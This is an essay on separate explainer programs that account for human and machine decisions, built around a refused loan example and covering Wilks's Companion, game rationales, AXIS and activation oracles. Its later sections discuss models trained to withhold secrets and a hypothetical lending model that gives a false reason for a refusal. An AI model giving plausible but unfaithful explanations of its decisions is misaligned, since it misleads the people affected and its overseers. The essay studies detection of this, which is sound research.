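# Separate explainer agents for human and machine decision-makers

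## What a separate explainer is

A separate explainer is software that accompanies a person or a machine and explains their choices without making any itself. In *A moral companion*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks proposed such a program for ethical decisions. He called it an orthosis, after the medical word for a brace that supports a limb without replacing it. He meant it for people as much as for computers, because he thought human action was as opaque as much machine decision-making.

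Separate explainers belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of computer science that tries to make the results of programs understandable to people. Much of the demand for it comes from machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past examples, often in a form that even its programmers cannot read. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2018) loosely defined the field as an agent revealing the causes of "its or another agent's decision making", and a separate explainer does this only for another agent's decisions.

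### One refusal, told twice

A woman applies to a lender for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year, she owes £12,000, and she lives in a postcode where many earlier borrowers failed to repay. A loan officer reads the application and turns it down. She asks why, and he tells her that her debts are high for someone on her income. He believes this. Yet he would have lent to a woman with the same income and the same debts who lived across the river, and he would have turned this applicant down even if she had owed nothing. (The example is invented, so these facts about him are simply given. In a real bank nobody, the officer included, might know them.)

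Now replace the officer with a scoring model, a program that turns an application into a number and compares the number with a pass mark. This one is a toy. It adds 2 points for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 1 for every £1,000 of debt, subtracts 15 if the postcode is on the lender's list of bad districts, and approves any application that reaches 46. The applicant scores 33. Changing one feature of her application and leaving the others alone produces what philosophers call a counterfactual case, and a few of these show what the refusal depended on:

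| Case | Income | Debts | Postcode | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual application | +60 | −12 | −15 | 33 | refusal |
| The same, with no debts | +60 | 0 | −15 | 45 | refusal |
| The same, from across the river | +60 | −12 | 0 | 48 | approval |
| The same, with an income of £40,000 | +80 | −12 | −15 | 53 | approval |

All three features went into the score, but clearing her debts would have left her one point short. Nobody with her income and postcode gets the loan, however little they owe.

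Many definitions of a cause rest on comparisons of this kind. Under the simplest, as Miller describes it, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. A stricter version by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which he also describes, has three conditions: the cause and the effect both occurred, the effect would not have occurred if the cause had been different, and the cause includes nothing irrelevant. Her postcode meets all three conditions, and so does her income, since she would have got the loan if she had earned £6,500 more a year. Her debts fail the second condition, because she would have been refused the loan even if they had been different.

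That leaves two causes, and which one to name depends on what she is asking. Miller's survey found that people usually want to know why something happened instead of something else they had in mind, which he calls the foil. If she wonders why the lender refused her and not a colleague across the river who earns and owes the same, the answer is the postcode. If she is thinking of her next-door neighbour, who owes the same but earns £40,000, the answer is income. Her debts explain neither difference, because both people owe as much as she does.

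### Where the account comes from

A decision-maker is any person, institution or machine whose choice somebody wants explained. The officer and the scoring model are both decision-makers. So is the lender, because it hired the officer or installed the model and set the pass mark.

When the officer talks about debts, he is giving a self-explanation, which is an account of a decision given by whoever made it. Some machines can do this too. If the lender had used a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to decide on applications, a clerk could ask it about any refusal and get a fluent paragraph of reasons.

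A built-in explanation is produced from the same knowledge and the same steps as the decision. In the toy model, the sum that gives 33 also shows where the 33 came from. *GENETH*, which describes a program for analysing ethical dilemmas, gives a more ambitious example, in which a principle ranks the possible actions by ethical preference and the machine takes an action from the top of the ranking. If the principle is written out explicitly, it also supplies the logical grounds for preferring that action to the others.

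Even when the same system makes a decision and explains it, the explanation may not be built into the decision process. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a language model may process its input one way to reach an answer and another way to compose the explanation. Its stated reasons then need not show how it reached the answer, and the same may be true of the officer's.

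A built-in explanation is also not always enough. Miller distinguishes finding the causes of a decision from explaining it to someone, and he doubts that a layperson could make much of a chain of causes, however clearly a program displayed it. An applicant could follow three lines of arithmetic but would struggle with a model that has several hundred inputs. A person or program would still have to pick out the one or two causes that answer the applicant's question.

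When a lender refuses a loan application, a separate explainer would receive the application and the refusal, perhaps along with some of the lender's earlier decisions, and return its own account of the decision. For example, it might say that the lender refused the application because of the applicant's postcode, and that the same income and debts would have been enough at an address across the river. The explainer is separate because it cannot change the applicant's score or the pass mark. A senior officer who reviews refusals and can reverse them is therefore not a separate explainer, however well she explains them.

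### Cause, merit and compliance

Someone who demands an explanation from a lender may want to know what caused the refusal, whether it was right, or whether it followed the rules. People easily confuse these questions, perhaps because familiar institutions answer them all together. Wilks observes that the legal system, for example, decides guilt, imposes punishment, and explains what people did by their motives and desires.

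Here, only an account of what caused the refusal counts as an explanation, which is a narrower definition than some philosophers would like. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) criticizes Miller's survey for dealing mainly with causes and leaving out every non-causal kind of explanation, and Miller says he set those aside. For a loan, though, the causal question is the one people most often seem to answer but get wrong.

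A justification is a reason why a decision was right, whether or not it moved the decision-maker. Miller similarly holds that a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. What the officer said about debts is a tolerable justification, because £12,000 is a lot to owe on £30,000 a year and a cautious lender might refuse on that ground alone. But this officer refused because of where she lived. Telling her so would have been a true explanation, though most people would think it didn't justify the decision at all.

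An audit checks decisions against a standard, and need not establish why anyone made them. Suppose the lender's own policy forbids the use of postcodes. An auditor can send in pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, count the refusals, and report a breach. The auditor need not find out whether a manager deliberately drew up a list of postcodes to refuse or the officer once lost money on a street nearby. If the lender's only policy were to answer every applicant within fourteen days, a refusal sent on time would pass the audit even if it had the same cause.

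Answering one of the three questions doesn't answer the other two. The same refusal can be sensible, violate policy, and have a cause unrelated to what made it sensible.

### Convincing and true

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces those who hear it, true or not, and faithfulness is the degree to which it names what actually produced the decision. The officer's explanation, "Your debts are too high," has the merit of being plausible, but it is unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank use a common definition for language models, on which a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's answer. They stress that a program can produce a reasonable-sounding explanation that doesn't represent that process.

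The difference harms the applicant. If she believes the officer, spends three years clearing the £12,000, and applies again on the same salary, the scoring model will give her 45 points and the lender will turn her down again. She also loses the chance to object to the use of her postcode, because she doesn't know about it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) considered whether the field was producing explanations that let affected people and regulators understand, discuss and possibly contest a decision.

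The officer's sincerity does not help her. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons a confabulation. It misleads the hearer just as a lie would, and it may be harder to catch because the speaker has nothing to hide.

There is some reason to think that plausibility and faithfulness often diverge. *Human-centric justification of machine learning predictions* describes an earlier study, apparently of film recommendations, in which people were most satisfied by simple, conclusive explanations, such as a single strong feature like a favourite actor. Complex justifications, and those that mentioned the model's confidence, did worse than no explanation. Satisfaction is not quite the same as belief, and film recommendations differ from loan decisions. Still, a lender that chose its explanations by how well customers liked them would drift towards short, firm answers like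 the officer's.

In a survey meant to improve explanations, Miller writes that when the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading them that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. A less likely explanation may then serve better if it convinces them and leads them to act in some positive way. He acknowledges that the explainer and the hearer want different things in such cases. For example, a lender may want an applicant to leave content, when she wants to know what to change.

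A faithful explanation doesn't have to be complete, however. On Miller's evidence, people rarely expect the full cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes from a very long list. An explanation that names the postcode and leaves out income is faithful enough as an answer about the colleague across the river.

### McDermott's distinction

A separate explainer deals with ethical decisions without making any. Wilks quotes Drew McDermott, another computer scientist, who in 2008 distinguished two things "machine ethics" could mean. It could mean trying to make a machine duplicate the kind of decision that counts as ethical when a person makes it, or it could mean modelling the reasoning that people, or idealized people, might use to reach ethical conclusions. A program of the first kind would grant and refuse loans as a decent loan officer does, while one of the second kind would represent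 how an officer gets from an application to a decision and might never decide on a loan itself. Wilks calls the modelling task the ethical explanation problem, and he wants his orthosis to solve it.

Much work in the field has gone into machines that make decisions. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, hope for autonomous machines that people could trust to make correct ethical decisions. *What Matters to a Machine?* (McDermott, 2011) argued that ethical behaviour is extremely difficult to automate. According to Anderson and Anderson's *Introduction* (2011) to the part of the book that contains his chapter, McDermott took the typical ethical dilemma to be a case of temptation, in which a person knows what is right but self-interest inclines them to do something else. He thought machines were most unlikely to have such dilemmas. Critics answer that in a dilemma one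 normally does not know which course is right. This argument concerns machines that decide, and a program that explains an officer's decision does not obviously need temptations of its own to report that the officer gave in to one.

Explaining a decision takes more than modelling moral reasoning, though, and Wilks understates the difference. McDermott's phrase is about idealized people, and an idealized loan officer would ignore the postcode. A faithful model of that officer's reasoning might well reject the woman's application because she had high debts on a modest income, which is the reason the real officer gave her. The model would then have produced another justification. It would explain the decision only if it modelled the reasoning of the decision-maker who turned her down.

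### Four views of what the applicant should get

Wilks would give the loan officer or the scoring model a companion that explains decisions but does not make them. A rival view is that the lender should use only decision-makers with built-in explanations, so that no one has to reconstruct the explanations from outside. A third view is that the lender's refusals should be checked against a standard, without examining the reasons for them. A fourth is that whoever refuses an applicant owes her his own reasons, which a third party cannot give for him.

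Some of their disagreements are factual. One is whether the officer knows why he refused in a way that an observer with the same evidence could not, which philosophers call privileged access. If he does, a separate explainer starts at a disadvantage; if not, his own account deserves no special credit. Another is whether an explainer with no part in the refusal would be more honest about it, or only more detached. A third is how well explanations can be tested. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the existing tests of language models' explanations show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. If nobody can do better than that, an audit looks more attractive, because it needs no account of reasons. They also disagree about who must answer to the applicant for the decision once a separate program has explained it, which no test will settle.

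## The proposal for a companion that explains and does not decide

Wilks took the word orthosis from colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, who had already extended it from devices for limbs to devices that aid thinking. In *Cognitive Orthoses*, Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) wanted researchers to build devices that extend what people can do instead of machines that imitate people. They defined an orthosis as something that corrects or amplifies an existing ability, whereas a prosthesis replaces a missing one. Glasses are an orthosis because they improve sight without imitating an eye. Ford and colleagues thought that the performance of such a device depends most on how well it fits its user. Some devices suit almost everyone in the same form, but others have to be fitted to one person.

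A program that explains a loan officer's choices would have to be tailored to his past decisions, goals and worries. He may never have written any of these down, but Wilks already had a design for a program that could learn them, called a Companion.

### What a Companion learns

A Companion stays with one person for a long time and gets to know them through conversation. In *Making Information Personal*, Wilks imagined one living with a lonely old person who wanted to revisit their memories. It could be housed in a screen, a handbag or even a furry toy.

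An early version, the Senior Companion, did roughly that. Wilks and Jasiewicz, in *CALONIS*, describe it as a prototype from a large European project that talked to older people about their photographs and stored facts about their lives from the answers. Wilks, in *Artificial Companions as dialogue agents*, explains that it picked facts out of the speech instead of parsing whole sentences in the conventional way, stored them with material from the internet, and did "primitive reasoning about people". For example, if a user said that the boy in a photograph was her sister's son, such a program might work out that he was her nephew. The prototype also had a model of the user's emotions, which the project never fully tested.

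Working out why a person refused a loan is much harder than working out who his nephew is. *A moral companion* connects the two tasks by supposing that the conversations go on for years. By then the Companion would hold the relevant facts about its owner's habits, tastes and past choices, perhaps including confessions crucial to explaining what he did. He might even consult it as a form of therapy, to find out why he had acted as he did. In *What will a companionable internet agent be like*, Wilks also asked whether governments or manufacturers would demand access to the information such a program held.

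Confessions are not always true, though. Wilks and Jasiewicz adapted the Companion for a veteran whose brain injury had left him with no long-term memory. At first a hidden person supplied the program's replies, and the patient went beyond yes or no more often than when a person spoke the same lines to him openly. In one conversation he said he was not married, while his wife, who was also his carer, could hear him. He always gave some reply, even a quite random one, so Wilks and Jasiewicz proposed to check his memories against his carer's account.

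Few owners are as unreliable as this patient, but a loan officer may sincerely believe that he refuses people for their debts when their postcodes also influence him. He will tell his Companion about the debts and may never mention the postcodes. To learn about them, the Companion would need a source of information besides its owner.

### The argument from equal opacity

Wilks argued for the explainer in *A moral companion*, and in 2019 he extended the argument with Marius Dorobantu, who writes about theology and artificial intelligence. They present it as a discussion and not as a proof, but it comes to something like this:

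1. People do not know the real reasons for much of what they do.
2. Programs that learn from data are just as opaque, even to the people who build them.
3. Courts and ordinary life demand explanations all the same.
4. Engineers may be unable to make these programs transparent, or may make them worse at their work by doing so.
5. Therefore an external explainer should run alongside both people and programs.

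The claim about people is empirical, and it is by far the most important of the four premises. Wilks supports it mainly with philosophy. In *Straw Dogs*, John Gray held that people act much as animals do, without first working through ethical rules or adding up consequences. Wilks answers that people do not act at random either, so something must cause what they do, even if they cannot see it. He adds that Sigmund Freud and the philosopher Daniel Dennett both denied, in very different ways, that introspection is a guide to people's real motives. He also mentions psychologists' findings that people seldom reason by strict deduction. But those findings concern how people think, and someone who reasons from past cases might still know which cases he had in mind. The premise depends on experiments that compare people's stated reasons with the causes of their choices.

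Whether a program is opaque is also an empirical question, and the answer varies by program. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, said in the 1960s that drivers would prefer traffic lights to a policeman because they could trust the lights to be fair and see how they worked. Wilks regards this as an assumption from before machine learning, and he is right about many modern programs. The assumption still holds for traffic lights and for the toy scoring model, which anyone who can add can follow.

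Probably nobody disputes that people demand explanations. Wilks points to the courts, to American government funding for research on explainable systems, and to European data protection law, which he reads as requiring such systems to explain their decisions. But demanding explanations does not entitle people to them, so the conclusion that somebody *should* build the explainer also needs a value judgement. Wilks indirectly supplies one when he observes that we can barely imagine social life without explanations in terms of motives and desires.

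Wilks's argument about redesigning machines was a reply to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that ethical machines must run on rules people can understand. He said that programmers would not build the current generation of learning systems that way, and that the systems might not perform as well if they did. Defenders of built-in explanation reject these engineering forecasts.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises, because it also requires that an outsider be able to find out what the decision-maker cannot report. The opacity that makes an explainer desirable is equally a reason to doubt that one would succeed, since if nobody can tell why the officer refused the loan, his Companion cannot either.

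The best answer is that people who cannot see their own patterns may still be understood by others. An officer may not know that he avoids a certain postcode, though a colleague who has read two hundred of his decisions could see it at once. The scoring model cannot observe its own behaviour either, but anyone can test it with as many altered applications as they like. An officer who saw the same application again with a new postcode would remember the first one, and might guess that somebody was testing him. So the argument survives, but it depends less on the word "equal" than it seems to.

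### How the explainer would work

*A moral companion* describes the explainer as an external system with "an ontology of rules, causes and outcomes". In computing, an ontology is an explicit catalogue of the kinds of thing a program can reason about and how they relate. For a bank, the rules might include the lending policy, the causes might include an applicant's income and the loan officer's fear of bad debts, and the outcomes would be approvals, refusals and defaults.

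The explainer would also compute points of view. Wilks had worked with Afzal Ballim on programs that represent what one person believes and what that person thinks others believe. They held that a machine has beliefs only if it can compare alternative states of the world. A cash machine therefore has none, because it has only one possible view of a customer's account. A program that could represent several views might distinguish between the applicant's actual finances, what the officer thought they were, and what he thought his manager would say about another loan in that district.

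Wilks gives no worked example, but the officer's case suggests what one might look like. Suppose he has just refused a woman and told her it was because of her debts. Three years ago he told his Companion about a borrower who defaulted, and that borrower lived two streets away from her. The Companion also has his past decisions, which show hardly any approvals in that district. It represents him as believing that the district is risky and that his manager blamed him for the earlier loss. It then reports that he refused the woman because of her address, and that the old default may be why her address mattered to him.

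Wilks expected such explanations to address feelings as well as reasoning. He agreed with David Hume that ethics is based on sentiment, and he assumed that the Companion would be able to simulate emotion. However, *On being a Victorian Companion* (2010) suggests that users might prefer the restrained manner of a Victorian lady's companion.

Most of these methods would not work on the scoring model, which has no childhood, fears or manager and cannot confess. An explainer would have only the model's inputs, its outputs and perhaps its code. By Ford and colleagues' definition, this explainer would be a prosthesis rather than an orthosis, because the model has no ability to explain itself that a device could amplify. The officer's explainer would also be a prosthesis if he could learn nothing about his motives by introspection. Wilks's metaphor therefore fits best if people have some poor but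 real knowledge of their own reasons, which is a weaker claim than the one he takes from Freud and Dennett.

### Courts and wrappers

Wilks's main precedent for the explainer is the court system, which he calls a social orthosis for deviant behaviour. A court takes no part in the act it examines and settles on the best explanation of what the defendant did. Wilks thinks courts may one day do this for machines as well.

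The comparison does show that outsiders can identify a person's motives, since courts sometimes establish a motive that the defendant denies or has never admitted to himself. But in court, each side has an advocate who attacks the other side's account, witnesses are cross-examined, and a higher court can overturn the result. The officer's Companion has no opponent, and it has been with him for years, hearing mainly his side. Even with their safeguards, courts convict innocent people, so a careful outsider's best explanation can still be false.

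Wilks also recalls a suggestion by Michie that, by Wilks's account, was not wholly serious. Some large programs, perhaps including those that ran air traffic control, were so old that all their documentation had disappeared. They seemed reliable, but nobody understood them, and they were often too expensive to replace. Michie proposed wrapping an artificial intelligence program around each old program to stop the old one from doing anything disastrous. Wilks notes that the wrapper might not understand the program inside, although presumably anyone could understand the wrapper.

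Michie's wrapper shows that a readable program can be useful alongside an unreadable one, but it is an odd model for a companion that does not decide. The wrapper would step in when a decision looked dangerous, and so would share in the decisions. It also would not have to explain anything. It could stop an air traffic program from sending two aircraft to the same altitude without identifying the cause of the error.

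Michie's published views are less favourable to the idea. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) discuss adding diagnostic displays and other aids to programs that people cannot follow, and compare these aids to orthopaedic shoes, which are a type of orthosis. The shoes may help a patient with a rolling gait, but if the cause is a deformed hip, the patient also needs surgery. They wanted engineers to change how programs solve problems, so that the programs would hold information in concepts people already use.

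Michie and Johnston wrote that people's mental structures cannot change, so those of machines must. If they are right, then of Wilks's two cases, the scoring model's internal structure can be changed but the loan officer's cannot. The case for an external explainer is then stronger for people than for machines, because people may have no other option.

*Machine Intelligibility and the Duality Principle* (1996) proposes programs with two layers, one that does the work and one that holds statements about it in a form close to ordinary language. People could question the second layer while the program ran and use it as a "window" onto the first. The second layer resembles a companion, but the design extends the usual separation between a program's specification and the code that carries it out, so it would suit a new program better than an old one whose specification had been lost.

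### Lawrence's embodiment factor

Dorobantu and Wilks looked to the computer scientist Neil Lawrence for an account of why human minds explain things at all. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defined a quantity he called the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ rate of communication

A desktop computer performs about 10 billion operations a second and can send about a billion bits a second, or around 10 operations per bit. For a person, Lawrence took a billion billion operations a second and a rounded 100 bits a second, which gives around 10¹⁶ operations per bit, so people can pass on only a tiny part of what goes on in their heads. The human figure is very rough, because he used an estimate of the computing needed to simulate a brain as a stand-in for what a brain does, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the human ratio would still be far larger than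 the computer's.

From this, Dorobantu and Wilks conjectured that because people can say so little, they had to become good at modelling the world and one another, so that a few words would be enough. In their account, people also model themselves, and this simplified, partly fictional self may produce their explanations of their own actions. Computers can share data nearly as fast as they process it, so they have not needed such models. Dorobantu and Wilks concluded that a good artificial explainer might need a deliberately narrow channel of communication, restricted access to data, or a body.

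An explainer built according to the conjecture might become very convincing, but nothing in the plan would make it faithful. This weakness comes from the conjecture's own source. Lawrence repeats a comparison of the conscious mind to a press secretary, who presents whatever the rest of the brain has done in the best possible light. A press secretary for the loan officer would say "Your debts are too high" whether or not debt was the reason for the refusal.

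The narrow channel also limits what the officer can teach the Companion. If he talked to it for an hour every day for ten years at 60 bits a second, Lawrence's maximum rate for speech or reading, it would receive fewer than 800 million bits. By Lawrence's stand-in figure, the officer's brain performs more than a billion times that many operations in one second. Most of those have nothing to do with loans, so the Companion might still learn what it needs. But the officer could not tell it everything even if he wanted to, and the press secretary would choose what he told it.

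Dorobantu and Wilks also doubted that the machine learning of 2019 would yield systems that could explain themselves as governments wanted. Machine learning has since produced chatbots that will give an explanation of nearly any decision on request, so the doubt is now about whether the explanation is true. Dorobantu and Wilks found nothing idolatrous in a moral companion as long as people treat it as a human artefact, rather like a diary. In their view, ultimate explanations come only from the Holy Spirit.

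### What the explanation would be true of

Wilks asks the explainer for "possible explanations" of why people and machines act as they do, and then for the best one, but neither has to be the actual cause. Suppose that every applicant with heavy debts the officer has seen lived in one of the bad postcodes, and that every applicant from those postcodes had heavy debts. His decisions would be equally consistent with refusing people for their debts and refusing them for their postcode. A Companion that had to pick the better explanation might well pick debts, since lenders normally refuse people for that reason. If the officer then approved a single applicant with heavy debts from another postcode, that would show the Companion was wrong. Wilks compares the search for the best explanation to scientific reasoning, but scientists go on to test their explanations, and neither he nor Dorobantu proposes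 a test for the Companion's.

A deeper difficulty comes from Gray. Wilks grants that talk of motives and desires may be "in some sense a fiction". If it is, a Companion that explains a refusal by citing the officer's fear of his manager seems to be describing something that doesn't exist.

A chess program shows what this would be like. Michie and Johnston report that in 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that defended with king and rook against king and queen, an ending that chess masters normally win with the queen. Thompson had made the computer work backwards through about four million positions and store the best move for each in a table. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried many times to beat the program and failed, although every position they faced was winning for them. It kept separating its king from its rook, which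 players learn never to do. The masters wanted to know its strategy, but the only answer anyone could give was that the move was in the table.

An external explainer that knew chess well might have found a plan in those moves. The plan could be true of the position, and so justify the moves, because separating the pieces did hold off the queen for longer. But it would be false as an account of how the program chose, because the program looked the moves up and had no plan.

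If Gray is right, much of what a Companion reported about the officer would be fiction, but not all of it. "He refuses people from that postcode" describes how his decisions change when the applications change. It can be true or false whether or not anything in his head can be called fear or prejudice. The part of Wilks's ontology that covers causes and outcomes could therefore produce true explanations even if the part that covers motives were largely fiction. Wilks does not separate the two, and the proposal would be stronger if he did.

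Wilks might reply that a useful public account is enough. People have long managed with explanations based on motive and desire, and the courts could hardly do without them. Such an account gives everyone something definite to dispute. An officer whose Companion tells him that he seems afraid of lending in one district can start to watch for that fear, whatever is happening in his brain. In therapy, where Wilks imagines a person consulting the Companion about their own conduct, an account might help even if it is inaccurate.

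The reply is weaker when somebody else has to act on the explanation, as the woman who was refused the loan does. For her, at least, the explanation is useful only if it is right about what would have changed the decision.

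## Design choices: what an explainer sees, when it speaks and whom it serves

The information and access an explainer has largely determine whether it can find out what would have changed a decision. It may have only a record of what the decision-maker did, or it may also be able to rerun the decision with something altered or read the decision-maker's internal states. Engineers have built explainers with each kind of access, though for video games, simulated cars and language models rather than for loan officers.

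### Behaviour alone

An explainer that sees only behaviour can learn what people usually say when they behave that way. A group led by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl built one for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) set out to explain a program's moves as if a human had made them, and treated the task as translating game states into English.

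For a later version, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, had 60 people play the game and say after each move why they had made it, which produced more than 2,000 moves with reasons. They then trained a neural network to produce similar sentences from the board layout, the frog's position, its last move and its remaining lives. For a step to the right, one version of the network produced a sentence beginning "I had cars to the left and in front of me".

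None of the listed inputs describes how a program chose its move. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale need not reveal the true decision process, and that they gave up some accuracy for speed and readability. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, told Communications of the ACM that the rationales justify moves but are not meant to explain the process behind them.

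The 2017 version's sentences were correct 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map, while a method that always used the most common type of sentence never got much above 20%. A sentence counted as correct if it matched a rule that the researchers had derived from human players' remarks. The test therefore measured whether a sentence suited the situation, not whether it gave the program's actual reason.

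*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes a study in which 53 people watched three game-playing agents make identical moves. One agent gave rationales for its moves, one only announced them, and one displayed the numerical values of its options. The rationales satisfied viewers most. But a program that has learned a game by trial and error typically picks the move with the highest value, so the numbers were probably the closest of the three to a faithful explanation.

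The 2019 work has a similar problem. One version of the network saw only a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, and the other saw the whole board. When 65 people compared them, 48 had more confidence in an agent that gave whole-board rationales, and 15 in one that gave limited-window rationales. However, Ehsan and colleagues had found that a program could learn to play well with only a limited window. If such a program were playing, a rationale about a log on the far side of the board would cite something the program had never seen, and viewers couldn't have caught the mistake. This didn't happen in the study because the moves in the videos came from human players.

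A network trained on loan officers' remarks would presumably learn to output "Your debts are too high" whenever a loan officer or the scoring model refused someone with debts. A better explainer could check whether postcode affected the decisions by comparing past results for two similar applicants with different postcodes, but it would have to wait until such a pair had applied.

### Running the decision again

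An explainer that can rerun a decision doesn't have to wait. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model queries a traffic simulator. The design follows a psychological theory about which causes people choose to mention. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the alcohol, because a sober driver would have missed the tree and a drunk one would probably have crashed even if other circumstances had been different.

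In one AXIS scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down sharply to turn right. Vehicle 0 moves into the left lane, and a user asks why. AXIS first converts the record of the scene into text. The text includes named manoeuvres such as "change left" because language models are poor at interpreting long lists of steering and acceleration figures.

The language model then chooses a query. It can *add* a vehicle to the scene, *remove* one, ask *what* a vehicle was doing at some moment, or ask *what if* a vehicle had carried out a different manoeuvre. The published example contains four queries:

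| Query | What the simulator returned | What the language model concluded |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 1 doing at time 40? | It was changing lane to the right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | Vehicle 0 changed lanes in response to vehicle 1 |
| What if vehicle 0 had kept to its lane from time 40? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | This would have been less safe and less efficient |
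| What was vehicle 2 doing at time 60? | It was yielding | It had no influence on the decision |

After each query, the language model reads the result and drafts an explanation. It can stop when it has enough information or continue for up to ten rounds, and on average it took about five. It then writes a final answer from everything it has gathered, which here was that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and slowed it down. Without the simulator, the language model GPT-4.1 had produced the plausible but wrong explanation that vehicle 1 moved ahead and created space.

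The *remove* query is the counterfactual case that matters most, and it resembles moving the loan applicant across the river. The *what if* query shows what vehicle 0 gained by changing lanes. If the car had not weighed those gains, they would only justify the lane change. But these simulated cars planned ahead by searching through possible courses of action, so the gains were plausibly part of the cause. The conclusion about vehicle 2 is the weakest of the four, because the model looked up what that vehicle was doing but never removed it to see whether anything changed.

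Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. Another language model, Claude 3.5, acted as the judge. It scored each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one the researchers had written, and it also used the explanations to predict each vehicle's goal and next action. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the language model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS:

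| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, though by less than the table shows. The standard errors are around 0.3 points, so the smallest gains could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used the judge's own scores to pick the best round of each AXIS run and reported that round, which favours AXIS over a model that answered only once.

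The predictions test simulatability, and the results are mixed. With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. AXIS improved its goal predictions for four of the five models, but for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 its next-action predictions were slightly worse than with no explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues suspect that the stronger reasoning models mentioned so many causes that they confused the judge. They did not test the explanations on people.

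AXIS did worst when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle from view. The tests its language models proposed seemed to rest on the assumption that everyone obeyed the rules of the road, and none involved somebody breaking them. A bank's explainer could fail in the same way. If its tests rested on the assumption that officers follow the lending policy, they might vary the applicant's income and debts but never the postcode.

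The method also needs something to rerun, and an explainer can rerun the scoring model but not the officer. Where no simulator exists, Gyevnár and colleagues suggest learning one from data, so a bank could train a model on the officer's old files to imitate him. But if debts and bad postcodes always went together in those files, the imitation might learn the wrong reason for his decisions, and tests run on it could then give wrong answers about him.

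### Reading the internal states

If a language model made the lending decisions, an explainer could examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that carry information from one stage of the model's computation to the next. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in English. The training set had about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage. Unlike models trained to explain themselves, the oracle takes no part in the original model's decisions.

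Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word, such as "moon", but never said it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting a model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. So activations can reveal things that a model has learned to withhold. If a lending model refused the woman because of her postcode but cited her debts in its letter to her, an oracle might reveal the real reason.

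It might also invent something. The oracle succeeded only 21% of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a separate test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a subtler problem called text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text, as any reader could. For example, an oracle that mentioned the woman's postcode might have recovered it from her application form without learning anything about the refusal. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people and then gave them only a name, so the text contained no answers to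 recover. Oracles for the openly available models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% before training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train an explainer without known answers. One copy of the model describes an activation in English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, and the accuracy of the rebuilt activation has to stand in for the accuracy of the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version that gives the describing copy more reward when the average squared difference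 between the original and rebuilt activations is smaller.

That paper tests whether the descriptions reveal things a model can't or won't state, such as the native language of someone who has written an essay in English. This would matter to a lender, because a lending model might infer an applicant's first language from her covering letter and never mention it.

But a description can lead to a good reconstruction and still contain falsehoods. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training does not reduce the rate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises another objection in its title. "Applicant from a district with many defaults" might identify an activation perfectly without showing whether the district affected the outcome. Reading activations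 is therefore a good way to find possible causes, but confirming this one would require changing the postcode and running the model again.

### Before, during or after

The officer's Companion could point out, before he signs the refusal, that he has approved hardly anyone from this district. This might get the woman her loan. But the Companion would then no longer be a separate explainer, and its later account of the decision would have to include its own influence.

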